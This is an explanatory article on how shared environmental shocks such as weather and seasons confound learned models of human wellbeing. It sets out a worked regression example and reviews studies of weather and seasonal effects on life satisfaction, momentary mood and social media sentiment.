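# Confounding by shared environmental shocks in learned models of human wellbeing

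## What is a shared shock, and how can it mislead a model of wellbeing?

A shared shock is a change in conditions that reaches many people at once, such as a heatwave, a change of season or a terrorist attack. It can change what people do, for example by leading them to cancel a walk, stay at home or see fewer friends. It can also change how they answer questions about how they feel or how their life is going. Reported wellbeing means these answers, as distinct from how people are actually doing.

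When the same outside event changes both a habit and people's answers about their wellbeing, records of daily life will show a link between the two, whether or not the habit improves wellbeing. Statisticians call the event a confounder, a common cause that makes two things move together. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, loosely describes confounding as a non-causal association that someone may misread as an effect, and counts shared environment as one of the two forms that are hardest to deal with in studies of social networks.

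A learned model of wellbeing is a statistical or machine-learning system fitted to data to predict reported wellbeing. The data are usually observational, meaning they were recorded without anyone setting the conditions by design. Such a model picks up correlates, which help predict wellbeing whether or not changing them would affect it. A lever is something that affects wellbeing when someone deliberately changes it. Mistaking a correlate for a lever does little harm while the model is only used to forecast. The harm starts when a ministry, an employer or an AI system tries to change people's habits based on the forecast.

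### What people judge, and over what period

How much a single day can affect an answer depends partly on the period the question covers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes standard question wordings for official surveys, and most of the wordings below come from its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025).

| Measure | What people answer | Period |
|---|---|---|
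| Life satisfaction | "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" (0 to 10) | "These days" |
| Cantril ladder | Which step they stand on, from the worst possible life (0) to the best (10) | "At this time" |
| Feelings yesterday | How happy, worried, calm or sad they felt (0 to 10) | The day before the interview |
| Momentary mood | Often one question on how happy they feel | Now, several times a day |
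| PHQ-4, a screen for depression and anxiety | How often low mood, worry or loss of interest bothered them | The last two weeks |
| WHO-5, an index of positive mental health | How often they felt cheerful, calm, active or rested | The past two weeks |
| Sentiment of posts | Nothing; software scores the wording of what they wrote | The moment of writing |

Life satisfaction is the most common of these in official statistics. According to the OECD, close to 90% of member states collect it in national household surveys. The guidelines leave "these days" vague on purpose, because interviewers want a considered judgement rather than the respondent's current emotional state, but a rainy morning may still affect that judgement.

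The questions about yesterday are more easily affected by shocks. The OECD recommends them only for surveys of at least 2,000 people, and ideally 5,000, because unusual days should average out over a long run of interviews. That seems right for one person's bad day, but less so for a bad day that everybody had, especially if the interviews fall within a few weeks. An advantage of the fixed date, according to the guidelines, is that analysts can match the answers to outside events whose dates they know.

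The two-week questionnaires are designed to filter out brief disturbances. If a respondent felt low on only one day of the fortnight, the coding rule records that as "not at all". A one-day shock should therefore have little effect on PHQ-4 scores, but ten days of heat could raise them.

Momentary mood is the survey measure most exposed to shared shocks. *Smartphone-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment of Well-Being* (De Vries, Baselmans and Bartels, 2020) reviewed 53 studies that collected at least two reports a day by smartphone. It contrasts mood, which fluctuates over the day and the week, with scores on general questionnaires, which are fairly steady. Thirty of the studies relied on a single happiness question. The median sample was 97 people, and the largest was 31,302.

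Social media posts differ from all of these because nobody asked the writer a question. The score reflects whatever the person felt like writing about, and a big news event can change both what people write about and who posts.

A model of wellbeing has the properties of the measure its builders chose. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, for example, uses life satisfaction from German and British surveys and the ladder question from a daily American poll.

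### Observing a habit and changing it

Interviewers for the Gallup World Poll, an international survey, have asked people on how many of the last seven days they ate lunch with someone they know, and on how many they ate dinner with someone they know. The poll also includes the ladder question. *Sharing meals is associated with greater wellbeing* uses both, and people could use the link in its title for two different purposes. An analyst might want to predict the ladder score of a stranger who shares ten meals a week. An employer might want to know how the scores of people who now eat alone would change if a new canteen got them to share ten.

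*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives notation for this distinction. The analyst needs P(Y | X), the probability of a wellbeing score Y given that one observes the habit X. The employer needs P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y given that someone intervenes to set X. Pearl uses the example of a shop owner who wonders what would happen if they doubled a price. The sales records include periods when the price was high, but it was high for other reasons, and customers may react differently this time. Pearl writes that passive observation alone cannot determine P(Y | do(X)), "regardless of how big the data".

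Other writers make the same distinction. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) separates prediction from "counterfactual prediction", which means predicting how things would be if the world had been different. In *Statistics in the Age of AI*, Sosa and Betancourt (2026) express the two tasks as distinct mathematical targets and conclude that high predictive accuracy does not identify a causal effect.

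A causal diagram with three boxes, labelled weather, walking and mood, shows where the gap comes from. One arrow runs from weather to walking, because people walk less in the rain, and another runs from weather to mood. A third runs from walking to mood, and a health planner wants to know its strength. In observed data, walking and mood are correlated partly because walking affects mood and partly because weather affects both.

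Suppose the planner gets people to walk a set distance every day, whatever the weather. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains that an intervention replaces whatever normally determines a variable with a fixed value. Here, that deletes the arrow from weather to walking and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. Weather no longer links walking to mood, so any remaining link between them is the effect of walking.

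This gap can also arise without a shared shock if mood influences the habit. VanderWeele, Mathur and Chen (2018), in *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference*, give the example of marriage. Married people report more happiness, and there is evidence both that marriage makes people happier and that happy people are more likely to marry. Researchers cannot separate these two effects using a survey that measures everything at one moment.

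### Three roles of a shock

In the diagram, weather is a common cause of habit and mood, and its effect on habit is easy to document. *Association of environmental, demographic and clinical parameters with physical activity in children* reports that children with asthma took 796 fewer steps on days with rain or snow than on dry days. They took about 1,200 fewer on the coldest fifth of days, and there was no clear effect on the hottest fifth. *The association of weather conditions with day-to-day variability in physical activity* reports that adults with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease took more steps on days with more sunshine and daylight and fewer on rainy days. Their steps also rose with temperature up to about 21.5°C and fell above that. Both groups have trouble breathing, so the effect sizes may not carry over to healthy people, but the studies show that weather affects a habit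 many wellbeing models would take as an input.

**A real cause of mood that no one can change.** A grey month might lower people's spirits without changing their habits. The weather would then add scatter to the relationship between habit and mood but would not bias it. The problem is that the weather predicts mood very well but can't be changed, and anything that tracks it also becomes predictive. A model that has data on umbrella sales but not on weather will rely on umbrella sales, even though reducing them would not improve anyone's mood.

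A shared shock can change how people rate their lives without changing the lives themselves. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, studied a survey that asked a random part of its sample political questions before asking them to rate their lives. Those people rated their lives lower than the rest of the sample did. Among people who had first judged the direction of the United States, only those who disapproved of it gave their own lives lower ratings. A week of bad news could plausibly lower ratings across a whole country in the same way.

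*How can the use of different modes of survey data collection introduce bias?* (Tomova, Silverwood and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols for a true value and its recorded version to work out when recording errors cause bias. The paper is about survey mode (telephone, web or face to face), but the same reasoning applies to shared shocks. A factor that shifts only the recorded outcome, and is unrelated to the habit, adds error without bias. But one that shifts the records of both habit and outcome confounds the relationship between those records, even if the true habit and outcome are unrelated. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* classes such errors as correlated because they have a shared cause.

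One event can play all of these roles at once. After a terrorist attack, people may stay at home, actually feel worse, and judge an unchanged life by a different standard.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Let Y be a person's mood on some day, X the amount that the person walks, and S the day's weather, with higher values for finer days. All are measured from their averages, and S has variance 1. Suppose that

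Y = bX + gS + noise

X = dS + u

Here b is the true effect of walking on mood, g the effect of weather on mood, and d the effect of weather on walking. The term u covers every other reason for walking more or less, and is unrelated to the weather. The noise is unrelated to both u and the weather.

An analyst who has no weather data fits a straight line of Y on X. The slope of that line is Cov(X, Y)/Var(X), the covariance of walking and mood over the variance of walking. Putting in the equation for Y gives Cov(X, Y) = b·Var(X) + g·Cov(S, X), and the equation for X gives Cov(S, X) = d·Var(S). So

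fitted slope = b + g·d·Var(S)/Var(X)

If b = 0.1, g = 0.5, d = 0.6 and Var(u) = 0.64, then Var(X) = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and the slope is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. Weather contributes 0.3 of that slope, or three quarters of the apparent effect of walking.

The figure of 0.4 is correct as a forecast. When a person walks one unit more than average, the weather is on average 0.6 units better than usual. The better weather adds 0.3 to their mood and the walking adds 0.1. But if a programme persuades people to walk one unit more whatever the weather, their mood rises by 0.1, a quarter of what a planner relying on the 0.4 figure would expect.

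The bias is a product, so it is zero if the weather has no effect on the habit or no effect on mood. It can also reverse the sign of the slope. Suppose the habit is an indoor exercise class, which people skip on fine days, so that d = −0.6. The slope becomes 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, which makes a beneficial habit look harmful.

The formula also works if the weather has no real effect on mood. If fine weather only makes people answer more generously, by h per unit of S, then h replaces g, and h = 0.5 again gives a slope of 0.4. If both effects are present, g + h replaces g.

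If the analyst had recorded the weather, they could correct for it using Pearl's formula for this diagram. The formula compares people who walked different amounts in the same weather, then averages over all weathers, and here it recovers 0.1. It works only if weather is the sole common cause, and Pearl points out that data on these three variables can't be used to test that assumption.

Which variables to adjust for also depends on which effect the analyst wants to estimate. VanderWeele and colleagues advise adjusting for common causes but not for steps on the path from cause to outcome. Weather is a common cause of walking and mood, so an analyst estimating the effect of walking on mood would adjust for it. If the analyst instead wants the total effect of weather on mood, walking is a step on the path, and holding it fixed would give 0.5 instead of the full effect of 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.56.

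### Why more people on the same days do not help

Suppose the study has run for thirty days with a hundred participants, and its funders pay for ten thousand. Adding participants averages out whatever differs from person to person, which in the example means u and the noise. It doesn't average out S, because S is the same for everyone on a given day. The bias term g·d·Var(S)/Var(X) does not depend on the number of participants.

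The value the slope settles near as more people join depends on the variance of the weather over the days in the study. If the weather varied little over those thirty days, with a variance of 0.5, the slope would settle near 0.28, and if it was unusually changeable, with a variance of 2, the slope would settle near 0.54. Adding days brings the variance back towards 1 and the slope towards 0.4. Neither adding people nor adding days brings the slope to 0.1.

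The exception is when all the observations come from a single day, because the weather then does not vary and the slope is 0.1. Day fixed effects use the same idea by giving each day its own baseline, so that people are compared only within the same day. This works only if the weather affects everyone alike. If people who love the outdoors both walk more and cheer up more in the sun, comparisons within a day are still confounded. *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks* (Hahn, Kuersteiner and Mazzocco, 2015) makes a related point about models of economic decisions in which people plan around possible shocks. Data from one period contain no information about how such shocks vary over time, and adding a separate baseline for each period generally does not remove the bias.

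A bigger sample can make matters worse by making the wrong answer look certain. *Cross-Section Regression with Common Shocks* (Andrews, 2005) works out when an ordinary regression remains reliable under a common shock and when it fails. When it fails, the usual test statistics grow without limit as the sample grows, even if the true effect is zero. The walking example behaves in much the same way. If b is 0, so that walking does nothing, the fitted slope is still 0.3. Analysts commonly treat a t statistic above 2 as evidence of an effect. If the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 1, the textbook t statistic is about 3 with a hundred independent-looking records, 30 with ten thousand and 300 with a million.

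Shared shocks also make estimates less precise, which Ogburn treats as a separate problem from confounding. When people's answers rise and fall together, each extra answer partly repeats the others, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of people. If every pair of people has the same correlation r, Ogburn's formula for the effective sample size reduces to n/(1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.05, a thousand people interviewed on one day provide about as much information about average mood as 20 independent people would, and a million provide hardly more.

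A more capable model would not avoid this bias. Suppose that in one world, as above, walking has an effect of 0.1 on mood and weather accounts for the rest of the association. In another, weather has no effect on mood and walking has an effect of 0.4. Suppose also that all the quantities follow bell curves, the second world has slightly more noise, and each record comes from a different day and omits the weather. The two worlds produce exactly the same distribution of walking and mood. Sosa and Betancourt prove that in such cases no estimation method can converge on the right answer in both worlds, however much data of the same kind is collected and however capable the AI that analyses it. Telling the worlds apart would require a different kind of information, such as a record of the weather or an experiment that assigns walks at random.

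## Does the weather change how people say they feel?

In 1983 the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published the best-known study of weather and reported wellbeing, a telephone survey of 84 people. *Mood as Information* (Schwarz and Clore, 2003) describes how they ran it. They took phone numbers from the University of Illinois student directory, assigned them to sunny or rainy weather, and waited for suitable days. The sunny days were the first two of spring after a long grey spell. The rainy days came several days into a new spell of low cloud and rain. An interviewer who pretended to be calling from out of town asked a few questions about life satisfaction. Before these questions, the interviewer asked some students in passing what the weather was like, told others that the survey was about weather and mood, and didn't mention the weather to the rest.

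When the interviewer didn't mention the weather, students rated their lives at 6.57 out of 10 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy days, according to Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2012), in *Subjective Well-Being*. When the interviewer did mention it, ratings on rainy days rose enough to close the gap.

### Mood as information

Schwarz and Clore's explanation is that people who have to judge something complicated implicitly ask themselves, "How do I feel about this?" They may then mistake their current mood for a response to the thing they are judging. Someone who feels gloomy because of the rain may conclude that their life is going badly. If a caller mentions the rain, that person attributes the gloom to the weather and stops treating it as evidence about their life.

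The main rival theory at the time was that bad moods bring bad memories to mind, and that people judge their lives by those memories. *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983) reports a laboratory experiment with 61 undergraduates that tried to separate the two theories. Each student sat in a small soundproofed room and described a happy or sad event from their own life in detail. The experimenters told some of them that earlier participants had felt tense and depressed in the room. Recalling a sad event lowered life satisfaction much less among students who could blame the room for how they felt, even though they had described the same kind of memory as the other students.

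If this account is right, wet weather can lower answers to both main kinds of wellbeing question, mood and life satisfaction, but it makes only the life satisfaction answers inaccurate. A person who reports a low mood on a wet day does feel low, but their life hasn't changed.

The size of the 1983 effect, 1.71 points, is harder to believe than the explanation. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, points out that people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse differ by only about 1.5 points on the same scale. The sample was also very small. Two kinds of weather and three ways of opening the call made six groups, so each average comes from about 14 students if the groups were equal. Simonsohn calculated a standard deviation of 1.69 from the published test statistics. With that standard deviation and 14 students per group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect is roughly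 0.4 to 3.0 points.

### Large surveys of life satisfaction

Feddersen and colleagues looked for the same effect in an Australian survey that interviews the same people about once a year. They had about 90,000 answers from nine years of interviews. They knew when each interview started, so they could use weather readings from close to that time, mostly from stations within 20 kilometres. They used fixed effects for each person to compare someone's answers on bright days with the same person's answers on duller days.

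A day with one standard deviation more sunshine than average raised life satisfaction by 0.012 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A similar drop in wind speed raised it by 0.014. Rain and temperature had no clear effect. Lower air pressure raised life satisfaction by 0.016. The researchers could not explain this result, which is odd because low pressure usually brings cloud, rain and wind.

Simonsohn describes the Australian effect as basically zero. Feddersen and colleagues call their evidence robust and compare the effect to that of acquiring a mild disability. The two sides agree on the numbers, but the disability comparison seems to overstate the weather's effect. A mild disability lowers life satisfaction by 0.055 points in the same data, three to five times as much as a one-standard-deviation change in sun, wind or pressure. The circumstances of the interview also matter more than any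 of these weather changes. Answers fall by about 0.05 points over ten hours of the day, and rise by about 0.04 if another person is in the room.

Lucas and Lawless (2013) analysed the answers of over a million Americans and found no meaningful effect of the day's weather on life satisfaction. According to Simonsohn, they also found no larger effects on unseasonable days or on days unlike the ones before. Their result may not rule out an effect as small as the Australian one. A million independent answers would be enough to detect it, but people interviewed in the same place on the same day share the same weather, so the effective sample was smaller.

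In Canada, rain appears to lower reported life satisfaction slightly. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad (2017), in *The Impact of Daily Weather Conditions on Life Satisfaction*, used one survey that questioned new people each time, with more than 130,000 answers in the main analysis, and another that followed the same people, with about 10,000. They compared days within the same calendar month at the same weather station, so a November day in Vancouver counts as unusually wet only if it is wetter than other November days there. On a scale from 1 to 5, an extra 6 millimetres of rain lowered life satisfaction by 0.008 points in the larger survey and 0.011 in the smaller one, though the second estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Women and people in poor health were more sensitive to the weather.

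In China, Liu, Zhang and Zhao matched sunshine records from 824 weather stations to repeated interviews with nearly 30,000 people between 2010 and 2018. Dolan (2025) reports in *Can sunshine make you happier?* that people rated their life satisfaction slightly higher on sunnier days. Sunshine after the interview did not predict the answers, which makes it less likely that a slower trend explains the result. Symptoms of depression over the past week did not depend on sunshine on the interview day, but they fell slightly after a week with more very sunny days, as one would expect from questions about a whole week. The researchers warn that the weather may also affect who agrees to an interview.

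### Comparing people and comparing days

Weather studies disagree partly because of whom they compare. *The temperature effect on perceived income* notes that the Australian and Canadian studies, which found an effect, used panel data, which follow the same people over time, and had more accurate weather records than the studies that found no consistent effect.

In an example from Feddersen and colleagues, active people tend to be more satisfied than average and are busier on sunny days, so interviewers are more likely to find them at home when it rains. A survey that compares different people would then make rainy days look better than they are. Person fixed effects avoid this bias by comparing each person's answers only with their own answers at other times.

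In the Australian data, warmer weather appeared to lower life satisfaction when the team used baselines (fixed effects) only for month, or for month and broad location. The effect disappeared when they added a baseline for each postcode, which suggests that it came from differences between warm and cool places.

The team also found no effect of climate on life satisfaction when they included person fixed effects. Without these, living somewhere with one standard deviation more sunshine over the year was associated with 0.038 points more life satisfaction. The team thinks satisfied people are more likely to live in sunny places, either because they move there or because their families did. In Canada, too, climate was related to life satisfaction in the survey of different people, but the evidence was weaker in the survey that followed the same people.

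These climate results are less certain than the weather results. The measure of climate is a ten-year average for a place, so it changes for a person only when they move. The estimate therefore depends on movers, and Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad call for larger samples of them. Feddersen and colleagues conclude that climate change will probably have very little direct effect on life satisfaction. That conclusion seems too strong for evidence from people moving around Australia.

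The same issue affects comparisons with income. Feddersen and colleagues, using Australian data, say that ordinary changes in the weather matter about as much as doubling household income. In the larger Canadian survey, 6 millimetres of rain matters about as much as a 5% cut in income. The weather effects are similar in size, so the difference comes almost entirely from the income estimates. The Canadian estimate compares richer people with poorer people, who differ in many lasting ways. The Australian estimate follows the same person as their income changes, and doubling that income adds only about 0.017 points.

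### Do the surveys refute the theory?

As of 2012, Feddersen and colleagues knew of no study that had reproduced an effect as large as the one from Illinois. Simonsohn considers three possible reasons for this and rejects them all.

One possible explanation for the different results is that the first sunny day of spring affects people more than an ordinary sunny day. But in the 1983 data, the Illinois students were unusually dissatisfied on the rainy days, which resembled the days before them, and were not unusually satisfied on the sunny ones. Another is that the Australians answered many other questions first and might already have attributed their mood to something else. But the Illinois students had also had hours of rain or sun in which to do that before they were phoned. The last is that a national sample gives noisier answers than a group of students, but the Australian answers varied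 slightly less.

Simonsohn concludes that the data are overwhelmingly inconsistent with an effect of current weather on life satisfaction, but that this does not refute the mood-as-information theory. This seems right, because the theory is about what people do with a mood once they have it. If ordinary weather barely changes mood, a weather survey provides little evidence on whether mood changes life satisfaction. Schwarz similarly objected to Simonsohn that the original study was about misattributed mood and that the later surveys did not measure mood. Schwarz and Clore also cite later experiments in which emotions stopped influencing judgements once people had a reason to discount them.

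Feddersen and colleagues tested the theory another way. They assumed that people find it easier to judge their job, health or neighbourhood than their whole life, and so should rely less on mood when asked about these specific areas. They estimated 90 weather effects across nine such questions. Three were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce four or five. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad found much the same in Canada. Feddersen and colleagues also found that weather effects shrank as men gained experience of the survey, which they took to mean that the life satisfaction question becomes easier with practice.

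This is weak support, because the weather effects on life satisfaction are only just detectable. A study could easily miss an effect of 0.012 points on job satisfaction, and finding one significant effect and one non-significant effect does not establish that the two differ. *Weather as a transient influence on survey-reported satisfaction with life* (Barrington-Leigh, 2008) found that recent cloud affected life satisfaction, but found no significant effect of weather on a four-level happiness question. This counts against the theory, because weather is supposed to affect life satisfaction through mood. The larger Canadian study later failed to confirm the effect of recent cloud.

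### Mood, and the difference between warm and hot

Weather should affect answers about mood more readily than answers about life as a whole. In *The effects of weather on daily mood*, Denissen, Butalid and colleagues (2008) matched online diary entries from 1,233 people to weather station records. Temperature, wind and sunlight affected negative feelings, and people were less tired on sunnier days. Yarkoni (2015) notes in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather* that there was no such effect on positive feelings. Weather explained very little of the day-to-day variation in mood.

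That result is surprising because, as Denissen and colleagues point out, most people think they feel happier on sunny days. Yarkoni once spent nearly two weeks looking for weather effects in the moods that thousands of users of LiveJournal, a blogging site, had attached to their posts, and found only that people said they felt "cold" more often when it was cold. Yarkoni suggests several explanations, including that people get used to their local weather, remember the few occasions when it did affect them, and react so differently that the effects cancel out.

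The diary study gives some support to the last of these. People differed in how strongly they reacted to the weather, especially to day length, and their age, gender and personality did not explain the differences. The average effect could therefore be near zero even if the sun cheers some people up and bothers others.

In *How ambient temperature affects mood* (2023), Bundo, Preisig and colleagues had 906 people in Lausanne, Switzerland, rate their mood by phone four times a day for a week. The scale ran from 1 (extremely happy) to 7 (extremely sad), and the researchers counted anything from 3 upwards as a bad mood, which is a loose use of the term. For each 5°C rise in temperature, the odds of a bad mood fell by 7% (95% confidence interval 1% to 12%). When the researchers controlled for hours of sunshine, the fall was only 3% and could have been due to chance, so some of the apparent benefit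 of warmth may come from sunshine.

People who scored high for neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotion, felt better in warmer weather, while those who scored low felt the same or slightly worse. The study's most striking figure, nearly triple the odds of a bad mood among people with schizophrenia, is based on only seven people.

Dey, Lateef and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Daily Outdoor Temperature and Subjective Real-time Ratings of Emotional States*, ran a similar study with 452 people around Washington, DC, more than half of whom had a history of depression or bipolar disorder. They controlled for cloud cover and analysed each season separately. On spring days 5°C warmer than the seasonal median, sadness ratings were 5.7% lower among people with bipolar disorder and 4.3% lower among people with depression. People without a mood disorder reported less energy on warmer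 spring days and more anxiety on warmer days in every season but autumn. In winter, the bipolar group reported more sadness on warmer days. The team examined four ratings in three groups over four seasons, a total of 48 combinations, so two or three would probably pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. The isolated results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

Heat seems to have the opposite effect to mild warmth. *How weather conditions affect well-being* describes a study by Noelke and colleagues of 1.85 million people whom the polling company Gallup interviewed between 2008 and 2013. Above 21°C, people reported fewer positive feelings and more stress, anger and tiredness. This is compatible with the Lausanne study, where three quarters of the temperatures were below 18°C and the highest was 34.6°C. *Temperature influences mood* summarises earlier work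 in which Keller and colleagues found that warm weather improved mood in spring, when people spent more time outdoors, and worsened it in hot summers.

A study that fits one straight line through cold and hot days can miss both effects, because they partly cancel. This can't fully explain the weak survey results, though, because Feddersen and colleagues looked separately at the most extreme 5% of days at each end of every weather measure and found no significant effect on life satisfaction. Their interviews ran from August to February, which includes most of the Australian summer. Extreme heat may therefore worsen people's mood for a day without changing how they rate their lives.

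### What people post

Social media give researchers enough data to study rare weather. In *Weather impacts expressed sentiment*, Baylis, Obradovich and colleagues (2017) used 2.4 billion Facebook posts and 1.1 billion Twitter posts from 75 American metropolitan areas. Software checked each post for words from lists of positive and negative terms. The team used day fixed effects and gave each city its own baseline in each month of each year. They could then test whether posts in Chicago, for example, were gloomier than usual for that month on a day when the weather there was worse.

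Positive posts became more common as the day's maximum temperature rose to 20°C and less common above 30°C. Posts were also gloomier on rainy, humid or cloudy days. On Twitter, a day below freezing lowered positive sentiment 62% as much as the 2015 Carolina floods did in Charlotte.

Some of this could be people complaining about the weather, so the team removed tweets that contained weather terms. The effect of freezing days fell to 84% of its original size, which suggests that most of it was not talk about the weather. The effect on Twitter was about 45% as large as on Facebook, which had many more users and which the team considers more representative. But the two sets of posts come from different years, so differences between the users may not explain the whole gap.

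*Unequal impacts of rising temperatures on global human sentiment* (Wang, Guetta-Jeanrenaud and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 157 countries with 1.2 billion posts. The posts were all from 2019 and came from Twitter and its Chinese counterpart, Weibo. A language model scored them from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive) (Dizikes, 2025, *Study links rising temperatures and declining moods*). Above 35°C, sentiment fell by 25.0% in low- and middle-income countries and by 8.1% in high-income ones, with the dividing line at a national income of $13,845 per person. Moderate warming improved sentiment in cooler regions, as it did in the American posts.

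The team also projects that warming will make average sentiment 2.3% lower in 2100 than in 2019, after allowing for some adaptation as incomes rise. This projection is much less certain than the estimates for hot days, because it applies people's reactions in a single year to the climate eighty years later.

Neither set of posts comes from a random sample. Old people and young children post less and are probably more vulnerable to heat, so both teams suspect that their estimates are too low. Heat could also change who posts on a given day. If cheerful people go to the beach instead of posting, the city's average falls even though nobody feels worse. Baylis and colleagues also analysed individual users to check that their results did not depend on using city averages.

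### The effects on one scale

Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of the answers makes some of these results roughly comparable. For Lausanne, the conversion multiplies the log odds ratio by √3/π, which assumes that mood follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution.

| Study | Comparison | Measure | Effect | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz and Clore | Sunny against rainy days | Life satisfaction (1 to 10) | +1.71 | +1.0 |
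| Feddersen and colleagues | One standard deviation more sunshine | Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | +0.012 | +0.008 |
| Feddersen and colleagues | Best against worst sunshine, pressure and wind in the data | Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | +0.32 | +0.21 |
| Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad | 6 mm more rain | Life satisfaction (1 to 5) | −0.008 to −0.011 | −0.011 to −0.016 |
| Bundo and colleagues | 5°C warmer | Momentary mood | 7% lower odds of bad mood | +0.04, or +0.02 after controlling for sunshine |
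| Baylis and colleagues | Heavy cloud against clear sky | Positive Facebook posts, city average | −0.2 percentage points | −0.05 |

The figures from Wang and colleagues can't go in the table because they are percentage changes in a sentiment score, which depend on where zero falls on the scale. The Facebook figure is measured against the spread of daily city averages, which vary much less than individual people do, so the same change in sentiment looks larger than it would against the spread among individuals.

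Averaging also makes weather matter more in another way. Differences in sunshine explain about 0.006% of the variation in individual Australian answers. But if interviewers questioned 10,000 different Australians every day, chance alone would make the daily average vary with a standard deviation of only 0.015 points, which is about the size of the effect of one standard deviation of sunshine. Weather could therefore explain a good part of the day-to-day differences in the average, even though it barely affects each person's answer.

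These estimates imply that ordinary weather is a weak confounder for life satisfaction. In the earlier example of walking and mood, weather had an effect of 0.5 and added 0.3 to the apparent benefit of walking. With an effect of 0.01, closer to the Australian and Canadian results, it would add 0.006. Both survey teams ran their analyses with and without the weather and found that the estimated effects of factors such as income and marriage hardly changed. The bias could be larger for momentary mood, for posts and in extreme heat. It could also matter for conditions that depend closely on the weather, such as air pollution, which varies with the wind. Both teams advise anyone who studies pollution and life satisfaction to control for the weather.

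## Does reported mood follow the seasons?

Ordinary weather barely changes how people rate their lives on a given day, but seasons last for months, and many people think they affect mood. *Self-attributed seasonality of mood and behavior* (2014) covers 2,168 people in the Netherlands Study of Depression and Anxiety, which follows Dutch adults with and without these disorders. Of these, 53.5% said their mood was seasonal, and they most often reported low moods in winter. Healthy people also described this pattern, but less often than people who had had depression or an anxiety disorder.

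The participants filled in the Seasonal Pattern Assessment Questionnaire, which asks people to rate from memory how much their sleep, social life, mood, weight, appetite and energy change over the year. Researchers often use it to screen for seasonal affective disorder, a form of depression that returns at the same time each year, usually in autumn or winter. The DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, has recognised a seasonal pattern of depression since 1987.

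### Asking about the last few weeks

Researchers can avoid relying on people's memory of a whole year by asking about recent symptoms in different months, without mentioning the seasons, and comparing the answers. Winthorst, Post and colleagues (2011), in *Seasonality in depressive and anxiety symptoms among primary care patients*, did this within the same Dutch project, using dated questionnaires about the past four weeks from 5,549 people who had recently visited a family doctor. Symptoms of depression and anxiety did not differ significantly between seasons. Among 1,090 people with more detailed interviews, healthy people and those with an anxiety disorder had slightly more depressive symptoms in winter, but people with major depression did not.

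The most debated study is *Major Depression With Seasonal Variation* (Traffanstedt, Mehta and LoBello, 2016). It uses a 2006 telephone survey in which 34,294 American adults reported how many of the last 14 days they had experienced each of eight symptoms of depression. Their scores were unrelated to season, latitude or amount of sunlight. The team also found no seasonal difference among the 1,754 people who scored in the range for clinical depression, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *No Evidence of Seasonal Differences in Depressive Symptoms*. The survey was sensitive enough to show the usual higher rates among women and unemployed people, as Scientific American's *Study Finds "Seasonal Affective Disorder" Doesn't Exist* notes.

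Even very dark winters may have little effect on reported mood. In Tromsø, in subarctic Norway, people's current mental distress did not differ significantly by season, according to *Is there a negative impact of winter on mental distress*.

These surveys mostly compare different people, but *Two longterm studies of seasonal variation in depressive symptoms among community participants* (Kerr and colleagues, 2013) compared each person's reports from different times of year. The 8,316 reports came from 556 people in the American Midwest and 206 men in the Pacific Northwest, who each answered between 10 and 19 times from the ages of 14 to 36. Symptoms were highest in early winter and lowest in early autumn. The difference was modest, and sunlight and other weather over the previous two weeks did not explain it.

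Øverland, Woicik and colleagues reviewed 41 studies in *Seasonality and symptoms of depression* (2019). Participants in these studies were not told of any interest in the seasons. Thirteen studies concluded that depression was more common in winter. The others found no pattern, found a peak in another season or were unclear. The reviewers see some support for seasonal changes in clinical depression but not for a general drop in the population's mood.

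Thirteen out of 41 studies is still more than chance would produce. If the seasons had no effect and each study ran a single test at the 5% level, about two would find any pattern. Selective publication and flexible definitions could each explain some of the excess. One study found its winter effect only after the researchers extended winter to the end of April. A small real dip in winter seems more likely than none.

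### Evidence for lower mood in winter

Other studies that measured the same people repeatedly found larger differences. In *Seasonal variation of depression and other moods*, Harmatz and colleagues (2000) measured the mood of people in Massachusetts in every season and described the seasonal effects as strong. Depression scores were highest in winter and lowest in summer, with significant variation among women but not men. According to ScienceBlog, 329 participants had scores in all four seasons. ScienceBlog's earlier account of the results also says the effect occurred regardless of gender, so the difference between the sexes may depend on the analysis. In *Seasonal mood changes in 250 normal women* (1993), women from the Boston area filled in a mood questionnaire four times over a year. Their mood was worst in autumn and best in spring or summer.

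Data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, also suggest a seasonal effect in women. Among more than 150,000 participants, women's depressive symptoms peaked in winter, while men's showed no seasonal pattern. When days were longer, women reported less low mood and less loss of interest, but more tiredness. These associations were not independent of outdoor temperature, so they can't be attributed to daylight alone. *Brainstem volume mediates seasonal variation in depressive symptoms* covers 9,289 participants. Longer days were again associated with less low mood in women, but the result was not statistically significant after correcting for 15 tests. Because this group was so much smaller, the result is weak evidence against the original finding.

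The largest recent survey is *Will things feel better in the morning?* (Bu, Bone and Fancourt, 2025), which analysed about 900,000 sets of answers from 49,218 adults in England. Depression, anxiety and loneliness were lowest in summer, while happiness, life satisfaction and the sense that life is worthwhile were highest. The life satisfaction question asked about the past week, not "these days", which probably made it more sensitive to passing moods. The data cover March 2020 to March 2022, so they include only two winters, both during the pandemic.

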